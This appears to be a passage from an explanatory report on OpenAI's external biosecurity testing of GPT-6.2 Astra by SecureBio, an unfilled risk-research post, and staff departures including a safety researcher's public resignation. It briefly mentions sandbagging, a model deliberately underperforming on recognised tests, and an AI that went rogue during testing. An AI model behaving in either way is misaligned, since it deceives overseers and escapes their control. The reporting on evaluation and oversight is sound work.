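SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one without filters refused every request. SecureBio sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI fixed the fault quickly, but its own checks had either missed it or not yet covered this task when it sent the model to outside testers.

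SecureBio found mixed changes in capability and no sudden advance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on the test about human pathogens. It did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. These results agree fairly well with the small changes in OpenAI's own scores, which makes large-scale sandbagging on OpenAI's tests less likely, although a model that can recognise one company's tests might recognise another's.

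### The vacancy after March

OpenAI was still advertising for the biological and chemical risks researcher in early June, when a job board listed the post as a day old. On 15 July Axios reported that the company was hiring for it. By then the post had been open, continuously or on and off, for at least four months since the first news reports. OpenAI may have struggled to find the right person, or it may have wanted more than one.

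By 20 September the advert was gone. OpenAI has not said whether it filled the post, cancelled it or merged it with another, and journalists have not named anyone who took it. That is normal for a research job below the level of team leader. The new tests therefore cannot be credited to a particular recruit. Someone who started in the spring could have worked on them, but anyone hired after mid-July would have had only a few weeks before Astra's release.

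The 817 jobs that OpenAI listed in September included a data scientist for Preparedness. That fits OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, although a job title doesn't show how many people were left or how much influence they had.

### The October departures

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reported on 3 October that Robinson thought the company had prospered by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues clever and hard-working, but argued that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as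 it hurried from one launch to the next.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which rely on several layers of backup and on slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI already describes its protections against biological misuse as layers. Its testing fits the comparison less well, because its release schedule leaves little time for slow planning. SecureBio had only 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

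An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply addressed the accident Robinson had mentioned more directly than the complaint about haste. OpenAI had better evidence against that complaint. In the same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

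Three other researchers left OpenAI at about the same time. The company had investigated them and concluded that they had broken its rules on confidential information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October). CBS News did not connect them with the safety team, so Robinson's is the only departure of the four that was clearly a protest about safety.
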